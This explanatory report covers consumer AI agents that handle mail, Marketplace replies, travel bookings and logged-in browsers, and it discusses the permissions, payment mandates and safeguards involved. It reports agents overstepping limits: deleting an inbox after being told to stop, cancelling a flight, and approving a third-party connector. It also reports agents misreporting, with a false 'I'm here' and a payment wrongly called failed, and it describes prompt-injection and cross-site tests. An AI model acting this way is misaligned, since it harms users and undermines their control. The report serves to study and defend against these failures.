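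If this is accurate, Muse didn't bypass any control. Robb had allowed it to send Marketplace replies, and accepting a price, giving out an address, inviting a stranger over and claiming that Robb was at home all counted as replies. Meta promises a check before Muse sends an email or makes a purchase, but these were Marketplace messages, and accepting too low a price for a keyboard isn't a purchase. *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (Arntz, 2026), an article for the security company Malwarebytes, describes the risk that an agent allowed to answer messages on its own will also give away private details or agree to meetings in person.

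A clearer prompt would help with that, but "Yep I'm here!" would still have been false. Muse apparently sent that message without any information about where Robb was. A seller could knowingly allow an agent to give out an address and arrange pickups, and still not want it to make up an answer for a buyer standing outside.

Whether Robb consented depends partly on what was on the screen when he chose "Allow Always", which the public accounts don't show. If the prompt displayed the template with his address in it, he had at least a chance to see what he was allowing. If it only mentioned replies to buyers, he could hardly have guessed that his address would be included. The accounts also don't establish whether he had given Muse a minimum price, or how many "similar reports" Meta had investigated before his. The times come from Muse's message, but they fit a report by The Guardian, which reviewed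 messages from the exchange and put the buyer's wait at about 20 minutes. The evidence for the outcome of Meta's inquiry is weaker, since EconoTimes is a minor outlet and its account relies heavily on Robb. Still, Robb had little reason to invent the "Allow Always" setting, because it weakens his complaint.

### The inbox deletion

Robb gave broader permission than he realised, but even a very narrow instruction failed for Summer Yue, the safety researcher mentioned earlier. Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, described the incident on X in February 2026. Yue had asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told. The agent began clearing out the inbox and carried on when Yue messaged it to stop. Yue couldn't halt it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

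Yue said this happened because the agent had lost the instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. That text includes the user's instructions, the conversation so far and every email the agent has opened. When the window fills up, many agents replace the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary, a process called "compaction". The model can no longer see anything the summary omits.

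The problem might appear only after weeks of success, because a test inbox can be much smaller than a real one. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the average email takes up 500. A test inbox of 100 emails fills 50,000 tokens, so the instruction stays in the window throughout. An inbox of 1,000 emails needs 500,000, so the agent must compact the conversation at least twice. A summary such as "The user wants the inbox tidied; 600 old newsletters found so far" could be accurate and still leave out the sentence that prohibited the agent from acting. Yue had tried the same routine on a small practice inbox for weeks, and said that the real one was large enough to trigger compaction.

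The evidence for this account is Yue's own posts and screenshots. TechCrunch reported the story but said it couldn't independently verify what had happened to the inbox. Yue was admitting to an embarrassing mistake, however, and had no obvious reason to make it up. The cause is less certain than the deletion. In the screenshots, the agent replied afterwards that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, which doesn't fit well with the idea that compaction had removed the instruction. But Yue's question had just mentioned the rule, and language models often give plausible but false explanations of their behaviour, so compaction remains the likelier cause. The lasting damage may have been limited, because the agent reported that it had trashed and archived the messages, and mail services usually keep trashed mail for a while (30 days in Gmail).

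Software that required approval for every deletion would have protected the inbox even if the model forgot the instruction, because compaction can't remove a rule kept outside the conversation. After the incidents in the other two cases, Robb told Muse to check with him before agreeing to a pickup, and Bhatia told Instinct always to ask for permission. A user can't tell from a reply of "Got it" whether such a request changed a setting that the software enforces or only added a sentence for the model to read.

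### Letting an agent read but not write

Some people avoid the problem by letting agents watch their mail without answering it. Siegler, who refuses to let agents write even dreaded emails, gets a summary every morning from Muse, Dots and Duet. Siegler also used Muse to build a page that lists which messages need a reply and by when, with a link for answering each one. The page also tracks what Siegler is waiting to hear from other people, a feature Siegler hadn't asked for. At first Siegler still checked the inbox, but gradually stopped.

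Some arithmetic suggests why Siegler finds it tedious to review the agents' drafts, even without thinking them bad. Let w be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, r the time it takes to review a draft, and a the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Someone who reviews every draft and rewrites the bad ones spends r + (1 − a) × w per reply on average, so drafts save time only if

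**r < a × w**

If a short reply takes a minute to write and half the drafts are usable, the user saves time only by reviewing each draft in under 30 seconds. That's hard for anyone who wants to check the names, dates and promises. At the same rate, a careful letter that takes ten minutes to write allows five minutes for review, so a draft is much more likely to help. Siegler always rejects the drafts, so they can only waste time. People are tempted to turn on automatic sending for short replies because drafts that need review save the least time there, but a short reply can still contain a promise or an address.

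An agent that only reads mail is safer than one that also writes it, but it can still miss messages its user needed to see. Siegler jokes that "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" will become a common excuse, and a person who no longer opens the inbox has no easy way to notice what the agent left out. Permission to read is also hard to withdraw completely. Bhatia was uncomfortable to learn that disconnecting Gmail from Instinct reportedly doesn't delete the emails Instinct has already stored, so the user has to request deletion separately. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that with agents in general, a user who cuts off access can't take back the data the agent has already seen.

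### Whether a mailbox permission can stop at drafts

Someone who wants drafts but no automatic sending would ideally grant a permission that makes sending impossible. Microsoft offers one for its mailboxes, but Google doesn't for Gmail. The table shows what each company's main permissions allow an app to do, according to its developer documents.

| Permission | Read received mail | Write drafts | Send | Delete received mail |
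|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gmail: gmail.compose | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gmail: gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by moving it to the trash |
| Microsoft: Mail.Read | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft: Mail.Send | No | No | Yes | No |

Google describes gmail.compose as permission to manage drafts and send emails, and Google's broader permissions also allow both. An app with permission to save a draft in Gmail can therefore also send it. If a Gmail agent is supposed to write only drafts, its maker must enforce that limit by withholding the sending tool or requiring approval to use it. A user who doesn't want to rely on the maker can grant only gmail.readonly, have the agent show its draft in its own app, and paste it into Gmail. This is clumsy, but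 it prevents the agent from sending anything through the connector.

Microsoft states that Mail.ReadWrite doesn't include permission to send. An agent that has Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send can leave replies in the drafts folder, but Microsoft's servers will refuse if it tries to send one, even after compaction or a prompt injection.

However, Mail.ReadWrite also lets the agent delete mail. An agent limited to drafts in this way couldn't have sent Bhatia's email, but it could have emptied Yue's inbox. In Gmail, an agent with gmail.readonly and gmail.compose can send messages but can't delete the ones the user has received. Neither company offers a permission or combination of permissions that lets an agent read mail and save drafts without also letting it send or delete mail.

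Other permissions can undermine a drafts-only arrangement. Microsoft warns that an app allowed to change mailbox settings can create rules that forward or redirect messages, even if it can't send mail directly. An agent that can edit a calendar may send invitations to the guests. Anthropic's write tools for Microsoft 365 cover sending, mailbox settings and calendar events, so an organisation that wants to limit an agent to drafts has to check more than the mail permissions. These limits apply only to the connector, so an agent that can use a browser in which the user is signed in to the mailbox may still be able to click Send there.

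Even with these gaps, saving drafts is the best protection for messages that matter, because the user sees the exact text and recipient before anything goes out. It would have stopped Muse from inviting the buyer, unless Robb had approved the message without reading it. It would also have made Muse much less useful to him, since he wanted to avoid dealing with buyers.

### Delays, recipient lists and summaries

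Delayed sending applies the kind of countdown that Yan proposes to outgoing mail, so that the user keeps the convenience of automatic replies but has a chance to intervene. Gmail's own apps already offer an undo button, but for 30 seconds at most, which is meant for people who have just pressed Send themselves. A background agent's user is doing something else. If someone looks at their notifications at random moments, on average once every T minutes, the chance that they look during a delay of d minutes is

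**1 − e^(−d/T)**

A person who looks once an hour on average has a chance of under 1% of looking during a 30-second delay. The chance rises to 15% for ten minutes, 63% for one hour and 86% for two hours. The user must also spot the problem after looking, so the real protection is weaker. A useful delay for a background agent therefore lasts hours, which is fine for much email but not for chat. Robb's buyer waited for 23 minutes. If Muse had held its replies for an hour, the buyer would have received no false assurance at 9:27, but Muse couldn't have helped with a pickup that evening.

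A list of allowed recipients works without the user having to check each message. Arntz recommends checking who can receive information from an agent, because "Anyone who messages me" is very different from "people I approve". Such a list would stop an agent from answering a scammer and would catch many wrongly addressed messages. It wouldn't work for someone selling a keyboard, because every likely buyer is a stranger. It also doesn't control what the agent tells the people on the list. In the flight example, the client would be on any sensible list and might still learn about the hospital appointment.

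Withholding private information from the agent is a more reliable way to prevent it from disclosing that information. Arntz suggests using a public meeting place if an agent manages a listing. If Robb had entered a café as the pickup location, Muse might still have agreed to a bad price and left a buyer waiting, but it would have sent the buyer to the café. This is harder with email because a mailbox is full of private information, and the agent needs some of it to write a sensible reply.

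A summary afterwards requires the least effort from the user but also prevents the least harm. Robb got one that seems to have been fairly accurate, but it came after the buyer had left. Robb might have been able to cancel if Muse had sent the summary when it agreed to the pickup. Even a late summary can help a user correct a mistake, apologise and narrow a permission before the next message goes out. Summaries work best when the software builds them from the mail service's record of sent messages, since an agent that has misunderstood an exchange may also describe it wrongly. The people who receive the messages usually get no summary, and Robb's buyer apparently had no way of knowing that software had written the seller's "Yep I'm here!"

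## Agents that book and pay for travel

A bad booking costs the user a definite sum, which the seller may refuse to refund, whereas an apology can often repair the damage from a bad email. The agent can ask the user before it pays, but the fare can change while it waits for a reply, and the total may include things the user never requested.

### How a flight booking works

An agent first sends a route and dates to an airline's website, a travel site or a service such as Duffel, a British company that connects other firms' software to airline booking systems. The prices it gets back may be stored copies that were accurate when the site last checked. Once the agent picks a flight, the airline's system may return an offer of a seat at a stated price and on stated terms. The offer often expires in less than an hour.

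Just before payment, the booking system checks the price with the airline, a step known as repricing. Airlines divide the seats on a flight into batches at different fares. If another traveller has just bought the last seat in the cheapest batch, the confirmed price is the higher fare of the next batch.

The site then offers extras, such as a checked bag or insurance, and takes payment. After that, the airline issues the ticket, which is a separate record from the reservation. The reservation holds the seat, and the ticket shows that the traveller has paid for it. Payment can succeed while ticketing fails, so an agent that checks only the payment may wrongly tell its user that the booking is complete.

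| Step | Can the total still change? | What the user of a background agent may see |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Yes, and the price may already be out of date | Nothing, or a shortlist |
| Offer | Not until the offer expires | Nothing, or the chosen flight |
| Repricing | Yes | Nothing, or the new price |
| Extras | Yes, with each item | Often nothing |
| Payment | No, this fixes the total | An approval card, if the agent asks |
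| Ticketing | No | A confirmation email |
| Changes | A new charge may apply under the fare rules | An approval card, or only the charge |

US rules generally bar a seller from raising the price of a flight after the customer has paid. A hotel stay can cost more than the amount paid at booking, because some hotels collect a resort fee or local tax at the desk.

An offer's expiry time makes it harder for the agent to ask the user for approval. Suppose an offer lasts 20 minutes and the user looks at their phone once an hour on average. By the formula used earlier for delayed email, the chance that they see the request in time is 28%. If they approve it later, the agent has to reprice the flight. If the fare has risen, it should ask again, which may take another hour. This is the best practical argument for letting an agent buy within a limit that the user sets beforehand.

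### What "about $350" authorises

Suppose a user types "book me a flight to Denver on Friday, about $350" and goes to work. The agent finds a $310 fare, but the price rises to $342. It adds a checked bag for $45. It also leaves a pre-ticked box for travel insurance ticked, which adds $28. The airline charges the user's card $415.

The $342 fare is easy to defend because the user let the agent choose a flight at around $350. Someone booking by hand would have faced the same price increase. A careful agent would search again after the price rose, since another flight might now be cheaper, but the instruction covers the fare even if it doesn't.

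The bag is arguable, because "about $350" could mean the fare or the whole cost of flying. If the user had mentioned bringing a large suitcase, a human assistant would probably add the bag. If the agent added it because the user checked one last year, it was guessing. With the bag, the trip costs $387. If "about" means within 10%, the limit is $385, and the agent has overspent by $2. A $2 difference is a poor basis for deciding whether the user consented, but software needs an exact limit, and somebody has to choose it.

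The user didn't authorise the insurance. The website's designer ticked the box and the agent didn't untick it, so nobody on the user's side decided to buy it. But the fare and the insurance together cost $370, which is under a $385 limit. A price limit alone would therefore block the bag that the user might need and allow the insurance they never asked for. To control what the agent buys, the user also has to say which items it may include.

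If the agent had asked before paying, the user's consent to each charge would have depended largely on what the approval card showed. A card that lists the fare, the bag and the insurance separately gives the user a fair chance to refuse the $28 charge. If the card reads "Flight to Denver, $415", the user approves only a total and may assume that fares have gone up. The card should also state the refund terms, since a traveller whose plans might change could reasonably prefer a $390 refundable ticket to a $342 non-refundable one.

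### Where current agents stop

Most consumer agents pause before payment by default, their makers say. Muse can book transport and accommodation and asks before it confirms a purchase, according to Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel*. PhocusWire reports that when Muse books a flight through Duffel, the user approves one payment, and Stripe's Link wallet then gives the airline a single-use virtual card number. Muse can also book on an airline's own site, where it asks the user to step in for logins and approvals.

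Duffel's chief executive, Steve Domin, told PhocusWire that Meta is responsible for presenting fare rules and restrictions, and that its safeguards ensure the user has "a full understanding" of the booking. An approval card can't ensure that, because a user may approve a fare without taking in that it is non-refundable, even when the card shows it.

OpenAI has moved from having users make payments themselves towards having them approve payments its agents make. In 2025, ChatGPT's agent had the user take over for sensitive steps such as payment, an OpenAI spokesperson told Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales*. When a writer for Hospitality Net used it to book a hotel in Rome that year, it stopped and asked the writer to enter the personal details. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting dots pay, starting with US subscribers to its Pro plan, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT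 Wallet* (2026). For each purchase, the user sees the basket, the price and the card to be charged, and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026).

The new method protects the card number better, because neither the agent nor the seller receives it. It may be slightly worse for consent. Someone who types in card details sees the seller's page, with its itemised total and conditions, while someone who approves through the wallet could be relying on a summary that might omit the $28 of insurance.

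In October 2025, a Travel Weekly reporter tested Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, by asking it to buy a ticket on Southwest's website. The reporter was already signed in to an airline account with a stored card. Comet chose the fare class and filled in the passenger details, then stopped for confirmation because the reporter had told it to. The test doesn't show whether Comet would have stopped without that instruction. If it hadn't, it could have completed the purchase with the stored card.

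Buying travel automatically under a price limit still seems to be mostly a plan. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) suggests that coding agents could eventually buy computing services within limits their users set. Ordinary shopping is further along. In November 2025, Amazon announced that its shopping assistant could buy an item automatically once the price fell to the shopper's target. Goods are an easier case than flights because shoppers can usually return them.

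"Human authorisation" may be given before the time of purchase. Jo Lai of the travel company Hopper told PhocusWire, in an article on trust in AI booking, that an agent may fill a basket but needs a person's authorisation to complete the transaction. Lai's examples include a payment link, which shows the customer the purchase, and "stored credentials pre-approved by the customer", which the customer could have approved months earlier.

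Companies have commercial reasons to be cautious. AltexSoft's *Are Travelers Ready to Pay and Check Out via Agentic AI Tools?* (2026) cites an Expedia survey in which 66% of travellers said they wouldn't trust an AI assistant to buy or book for them. Expedia sells travel and benefits if people prefer established brands, but Fortune (2026) reports that Visa also expects most agent purchases to involve human approval at first.

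Some agents have also struggled to reach the payment page. Bain, a consultancy, tried to book with several large airlines and two online travel agencies using three kinds of tool, and none reached that page reliably. Browser agents that got stuck on date pickers and fare selectors sometimes looped for 10 to 20 minutes, and tools also often failed when choosing extras. Bain's test is undated, and newer agents probably do better. As agents improve, fewer unwanted bookings will fail by accident, so preventing them will depend more on the agents' approval settings.

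### Bookings and cancellations that users didn't want

Public evidence of unwanted bookings is thin. It consists of a handful of incidents, mostly second-hand, and nobody has published a rate.

In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) drew on internal Meta posts that described Muse giving users made-up information about purchases. Waldvogel (2026) quoted another passage from the same Reuters investigation, in which an employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. It is unclear from the quoted passage which permissions the employee had already granted, and one of them might have covered the booking. Matt Robb also believed that Muse had acted without asking until he learned what "Allow Always" covered.

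Meta's Muse agent mishandled a hotel booking during a journalist's test, according to Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary of The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. In that account, Muse told the journalist that a payment for two nights at a Marriott in Santa Monica had failed, when it had gone through. Muse had also made two reservations for the same stay, and hotel staff had to cancel one. AI agents write Le Fil IA's summaries and no person checks them before publication, so the details are uncertain.

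If they are right, the journalist had agreed to one booking but got two. Payment software often prevents this by attaching the same code to every attempt at a purchase, so that the seller can recognise a repeat. An agent filling in a hotel's web form usually cannot do this. It should check for an existing reservation before trying again, and the software around it should treat a second attempt as a new purchase that needs its own approval.

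The other cases concern Instinct, the agent that emailed a PR representative before Bhatia had finished the draft. According to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), one user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight instead. Another user had to pay a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant reservation he hadn't authorised. Both accounts come from the users' posts on X, and neither establishes exactly what the user had typed.

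A rule that the agent must ask before it pays might not have prevented either mistake. Cancelling a flight isn't a purchase, and a restaurant reservation is often free to make, even if the restaurant charges for a late cancellation. On many travel sites, customers have to press "Cancel booking" to see how much they would get back, so an agent looking up the terms may be one click away from cancelling. The rule for travel should therefore cover any action that could cost the user money later, as well as payments.

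The small number of known incidents is weak evidence that unwanted bookings are rare, even though Muse had over 10 million downloads within about two months of its launch, by Paul's account. The Airbnb case came to light only because Reuters saw internal posts, and most people who lose $50 to a bad booking probably complain to the company rather than to a journalist.

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned AI agents from booking its flights for travellers (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). Its stated reasons included the risk of unintended purchases, according to Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The ban is only weak evidence that such purchases are common, because an airline also has a commercial interest in keeping new intermediaries away from its customers.

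### Payment mandates

A payment mandate, the record of what an agent may buy, carries a cryptographic signature. The user's device uses a secret key to compute the signature from the exact contents of the mandate. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone changes even one digit of the price.

Google announced its version, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. When the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the seller signs it, committing to those items at that price. The user then reviews the basket on their own device and signs it, creating a "cart mandate". The card network and the user's bank receive a separate "payment mandate", which shows that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In the Denver example, the user would see a $415 basket that included the bag and insurance, and could sign or refuse.

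A user who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, and the agent can later complete a purchase that matches it. In the protocol's first version, an intent mandate could list permitted sellers and products, require a refundable purchase, and set an expiry time. It also contained a description of what the user wanted, which the agent wrote and the user confirmed. That version had no field for a maximum price, so a limit would have gone into the description. If the description says "about $350", the signature proves that the user agreed to those words, but the seller's software still has to determine whether $387 satisfies them.

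For payments by agents, Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number tied to specific agents and uses, and combines this with real-time approval of each transaction. Under its Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses similar tokens. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, which links the user's identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction in one signed record.

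A payment token can enforce a limit even if a website has misled the agent. A Stripe executive told PhocusWire that the company's shared payment token works only once and limits the amount, the time and the permitted use. If the token for the Denver flight had a ceiling of $350, the $415 charge would fail whatever the agent had put in the basket.

| Arrangement | What the user approves | What it can limit | Must the user be there at purchase? |
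|---|---|---|---|
| Google's protocol, user present | A basket that the seller has signed | Exact items and price | Yes |
| Google's protocol, user absent (first version) | A description and conditions, in advance | Seller, product, refundability, expiry; price only in words | No |
| Stripe's shared payment token | Depends on the product that uses it | Amount, duration, use | Depends on the product |
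| ChatGPT Wallet | Items, total and card | One purchase | Yes |

Supporters of advance authorisation argue that it hardly differs from buying something oneself, according to *What is Agentic AI* (Oman Observer, 2025, reprinted from The New York Times). This is nearly true when the mandate is precise. A person who signs for "one economy seat to Denver on Friday, no extras, at most $350 in total" has decided almost everything that matters to them. But a mandate for "travel up to $2,000 this month" lets the agent choose where and when they go, which is much more like a standing permission than a purchase.

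A mandate is also a useful record. Paul van Alfen, a travel payments consultant, told AltexSoft that delegated checkout needs a record of the customer's approval in case of a dispute. The record can show that the user's device signed a basket containing insurance, but not that the user noticed the insurance.

### Pre-ticked boxes and other manipulative designs

Dark patterns are design features, such as a pre-ticked extra or a hard-to-find "no thanks" link, that push people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Experiments suggest that they also work on software agents, even though software doesn't get tired or embarrassed.

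Ersoy and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built imitation shopping, streaming and news sites on which they could switch individual manipulative designs on and off. They tested six web agents with three language models. A single manipulative design on a site worked on the agents 41% of the time on average.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing manipulative designs, 600 of them generated and 100 from real websites. The designs steered agents to the manipulative outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Warnings in the prompt and separate guard models didn't reliably help.

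The two rates differ partly because the studies used different designs and agents, and neither measures how often an agent would leave the $28 box ticked. *SusBench* (Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. It inserted manipulative designs into the pages of 55 real websites and found that both agents and people were especially susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, and less so to more obvious pressure.

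Preselection probably works on agents because an agent can book a flight whether or not the box is ticked, and unticking it is an extra step that nobody requested. All three studies used models from 2025, and current ones are far more capable. But if *DECEPTICON*'s finding about larger models still holds, greater capability alone won't fix this.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang et al., 2025) found that people who supervised an agent avoided more dark patterns. Supervising also took effort and could narrow their attention to what the agent was doing.

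Before payment, ordinary software could add up the items the user requested or approved and compare the sum with the seller's total. This might catch the insurance more reliably than either the model or the user. Here the fare and bag come to $387 and the seller's total is $415, so the purchase should stop because $28 is unexplained. The check needs a list of the items the user wants, which is another reason for a mandate to include items as well as a price.

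### Travel rules that assume a person is reading

The pre-ticked insurance in the Denver example would break US rules. Since 2012, the Department of Transportation has required airlines and ticket agents to show the full price, including compulsory taxes and fees, when they advertise a fare, and has banned them from adding optional extras unless the customer actively chooses them. A 2024 rule would also have made them show bag fees alongside the fare, but a federal appeals court blocked it. The full-fare rule was still in force in late 2025, although the department said in September that it planned to revisit its rules on ticket pricing and advertising.

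A rule that requires airlines to display the full price protects the person who looks at the display. If an agent reads the full price on the airline's page and then tells its user only the base fare, the user is misinformed even though the airline has complied.

The US 24-hour rule suits background agents better because it helps people who find out about a booking after it is made. Under this rule, also in force in 2025, an airline must let customers who book at least a week before departure either hold a reservation for 24 hours without paying or cancel within 24 hours without penalty. By the same formula as before, someone who checks their confirmation emails every 12 hours on average has an 86% chance of looking within the 24 hours.

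But the rule applies to airlines, not travel agencies. Domin told PhocusWire that Duffel issues its bookings "under our agency", so a Muse user who books that way may have to rely on whatever Duffel, Meta or the airline offers voluntarily. The rule also doesn't cover hotels, or a flight booked three days before departure.

European Union law puts more weight on the moment of purchase. A website's order button must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear; otherwise the consumer isn't bound by the order. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking through Booking.com, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the surrounding page. This rule covers flights and hotels, but when an agent presses the button, the person who pays may never see those words. (A later section covers whether that person is bound.) EU law also bans pre-ticked extras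 and entitles consumers to a refund for them, so a European traveller who noticed the insurance could reclaim its cost.

EU consumers have 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but this right doesn't cover flights or accommodation booked for specific dates. If an agent buys a European traveller the wrong non-refundable ticket, the traveller generally has no legal right to cancel it for free, which makes it more important that they see the booking before the agent pays.

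## Agents that work inside logged-in websites

To book on an airline's own website, an agent usually has to sign in as the traveller. Once signed in, it can also read past trips, change passport details, spend air miles and perhaps close the account. The airline doesn't list these as separate permissions because it designed the login for one person who is allowed to do all of them.

### What a login gives an agent

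When someone signs in to a website, the site checks their password, and often a code from their phone, and then gives their browser a cookie. The browser sends this small piece of data back with every later request, so the site doesn't have to ask for the password again. The technology site Notebookcheck points out that anyone who has the cookie can get into the account without the password or the code. An agent that controls the browser sends the user's cookie with its requests, so the site treats those requests as the user's own.

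An agent with read-only access to mail through a connector could still send mail from a browser signed in to Gmail, because a browser login has no access scope like the connector's. It could probably also open the user's files and photos, since the same login covers Google's other services.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that a browser agent uses the same links, buttons and form fields as a person, so a site needn't build anything for agents. This makes browser agents useful on sites that will never offer a connector, but it also leaves them without a scope, because those sites have no list of what an agent may do.

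OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests asking ChatGPT to sign in to a utility account and compare plans. That task only requires reading the tariffs and past bills, but the login may also let the agent switch plans, change the bank account that pays the bills, or end the contract. Some sites add checks, such as asking for the password again before changing an email address. But these checks are generally meant to stop thieves, and few sites would ask again before showing old messages or posting a comment.

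### The user's own browser or one in the cloud

Perplexity's Comet, Claude in Chrome and Gemini in Chrome work in the user's own browser, so they start with the user's existing logins. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini can reach the same sites as the user, including signed-in ones, even if the user hasn't connected the related apps to Gemini. Someone who decided against connecting Gmail may therefore still have given Gemini access to it.

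A cloud browser runs on a remote computer and starts with no logins. ChatGPT Work and Muse both use one. OpenAI also offers a Chrome extension that runs in the user's local browser, and recommends it for tasks that need the user's existing sign-ins.

| | User's own browser | Cloud browser |
|---|---|---|
| Logins at the start | All the user's current ones | None |
| How the agent gains another login | The user signs in to a site for any reason | The user signs in for the agent |
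| Must the user's computer stay on? | Yes | No |
| What the user can watch | The tab, as the agent works | Progress in the chat, or the live page on request |

The cloud design is better for consent at the start, because the user decides about each site separately. In the local design, a person who signs in to a clinic's website to read a test result also gives the agent access to that site, probably without thinking about the agent. The cloud design is worse for consent later, because the agent can keep using the logins the user approved while the user's computer is off.

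Google's background agent, Gemini Spark (since renamed Tasks), works in the user's Chrome while the computer is awake and may move to a remote browser if the user shuts the computer down. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing there, but Gemini then tries to continue another way, which may include using the remote browser. To cancel the task, the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box. The remote browser waits for the user at sign-in pages, which limits the harm, but people who press Stop reasonably expect the task to end.

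### How ChatGPT Work signs in and stays signed in

OpenAI's cloud browser worked only on public pages when it launched in July 2026. It couldn't sign in or pay, so the task stopped if a site required either.

ChatGPT now pauses at a supported sign-in page and shows the user a secure form. Before the form appears, a separate model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the web address and the live page. The username, password and any security code the user enters go straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says the model can't see the username or password and that ChatGPT doesn't store them.

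The login lasts beyond the task. OpenAI says it "will persist for future tasks until it expires", but gives no length, presumably because each website sets its own. A bank may sign people out after minutes of inactivity, while a shop may keep them signed in for weeks. Suppose a utility company ends a session after 30 days without a visit. An agent that compares plans for ten minutes then stays signed in for another 30 days, or 43,200 minutes. If the user also schedules a weekly check of the bill, each visit may restart the 30 days, and the session may never expire. (A later section covers how OpenAI announced this feature.)

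By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. It also asks, in the chat, before actions that would be hard to reverse or would create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as confirming a booking or making a payment. Allowing a website doesn't remove the check before these actions.

The second check doesn't cover reading. If the user returns two weeks later and asks where they could save money, ChatGPT can apparently reopen the utility account and go through years of bills without asking permission, because the site is no longer new and the login still works. Many users would be glad of that, but they signed in to compare plans and may not remember that the agent still has access.

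### Seven browsers and the separation between websites

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code from one site from reading or changing a page from another. If someone has their bank and a dubious shop open in neighbouring tabs, the shop can't read their bank balance. The policy also applies to frames that a page embeds from other sites, such as adverts. An agent can weaken this separation because it may be able to read one site and type what it found into another.

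For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with AI agents in late January and early February of that year. They put simple facts, such as which animals someone called Alice likes, on web pages at two different domains. Then they asked each agent about one page and checked whether its answer included facts from the other domain. They also tested whether the agents would type into a page and whether they would follow instructions written on it.

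| Browser and agent | Read embedded content from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Followed instructions on a page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
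| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

All seven read pages as the signed-in user would see them, although Atlas, OpenAI's browser, first had to be switched to a logged-in state. Atlas in agent mode and Claude could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

The four agents that could read embedded content from other sites could also type into pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that a page could use Atlas's agent to obtain content from another site. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the same capabilities but refused to follow the instructions on the test page. The researchers concluded that in such browsers the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to misleading text. This weakens security because the same-origin policy is a fixed rule, whereas a model that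 refuses an instruction may follow a reworded version.

OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is partly fair, because in their test of page instructions, the researchers asked the agent to do what the page said, and a real attacker can't rely on a user to do that. But they wanted to know what would happen if an injection succeeded, and other researchers had already shown that injections could succeed against such browsers.

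An agent's memory can also carry information from one site to another, even without an attack. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, drawing on past conversations and pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a fake bank page could leave a false phone number in an agent's memory, which the agent might later give to a user who asks how to reach the bank.

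These results are ten months old, and the products have changed. Google now says it limits Gemini in Chrome to sites and actions relevant to the task, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how an earlier version of this limit determined relevance. They recommended in their paper that users avoid agentic browsers for now, but in their plain-language summary, updated in April, they instead advise caution, particularly with Claude's extension, which can run its own code on any page.

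### When someone else directs the agent

Text on a page can redirect an agent, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that their defences don't stop every attempt. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reports that attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its internal tests of known techniques. That rate is low, but an attacker can target many people. At a 0.08% success rate, hostile text that reached 100,000 agents would redirect 80 of them, and a new technique might succeed more often.

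The agent then uses the user's permission for someone else's purpose. The website accepts the action because the login is valid. If the user has chosen "always allow" for the site, the agent's own approval check may accept it too. The user did give each recorded permission, but for a different task.

An agent can also grant new permissions to third parties. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes agents that were given a read-only task but clicked the approval button for a third party's connector. One of them reported that it had resolved a blocker. This can do more lasting damage than one unwanted message, because the connector may stay in place after the agent is signed out. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists granting authorisations among the actions that need the user's explicit permission in every mode. This is the right rule, and it would be stronger if the website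 also required a person to confirm.

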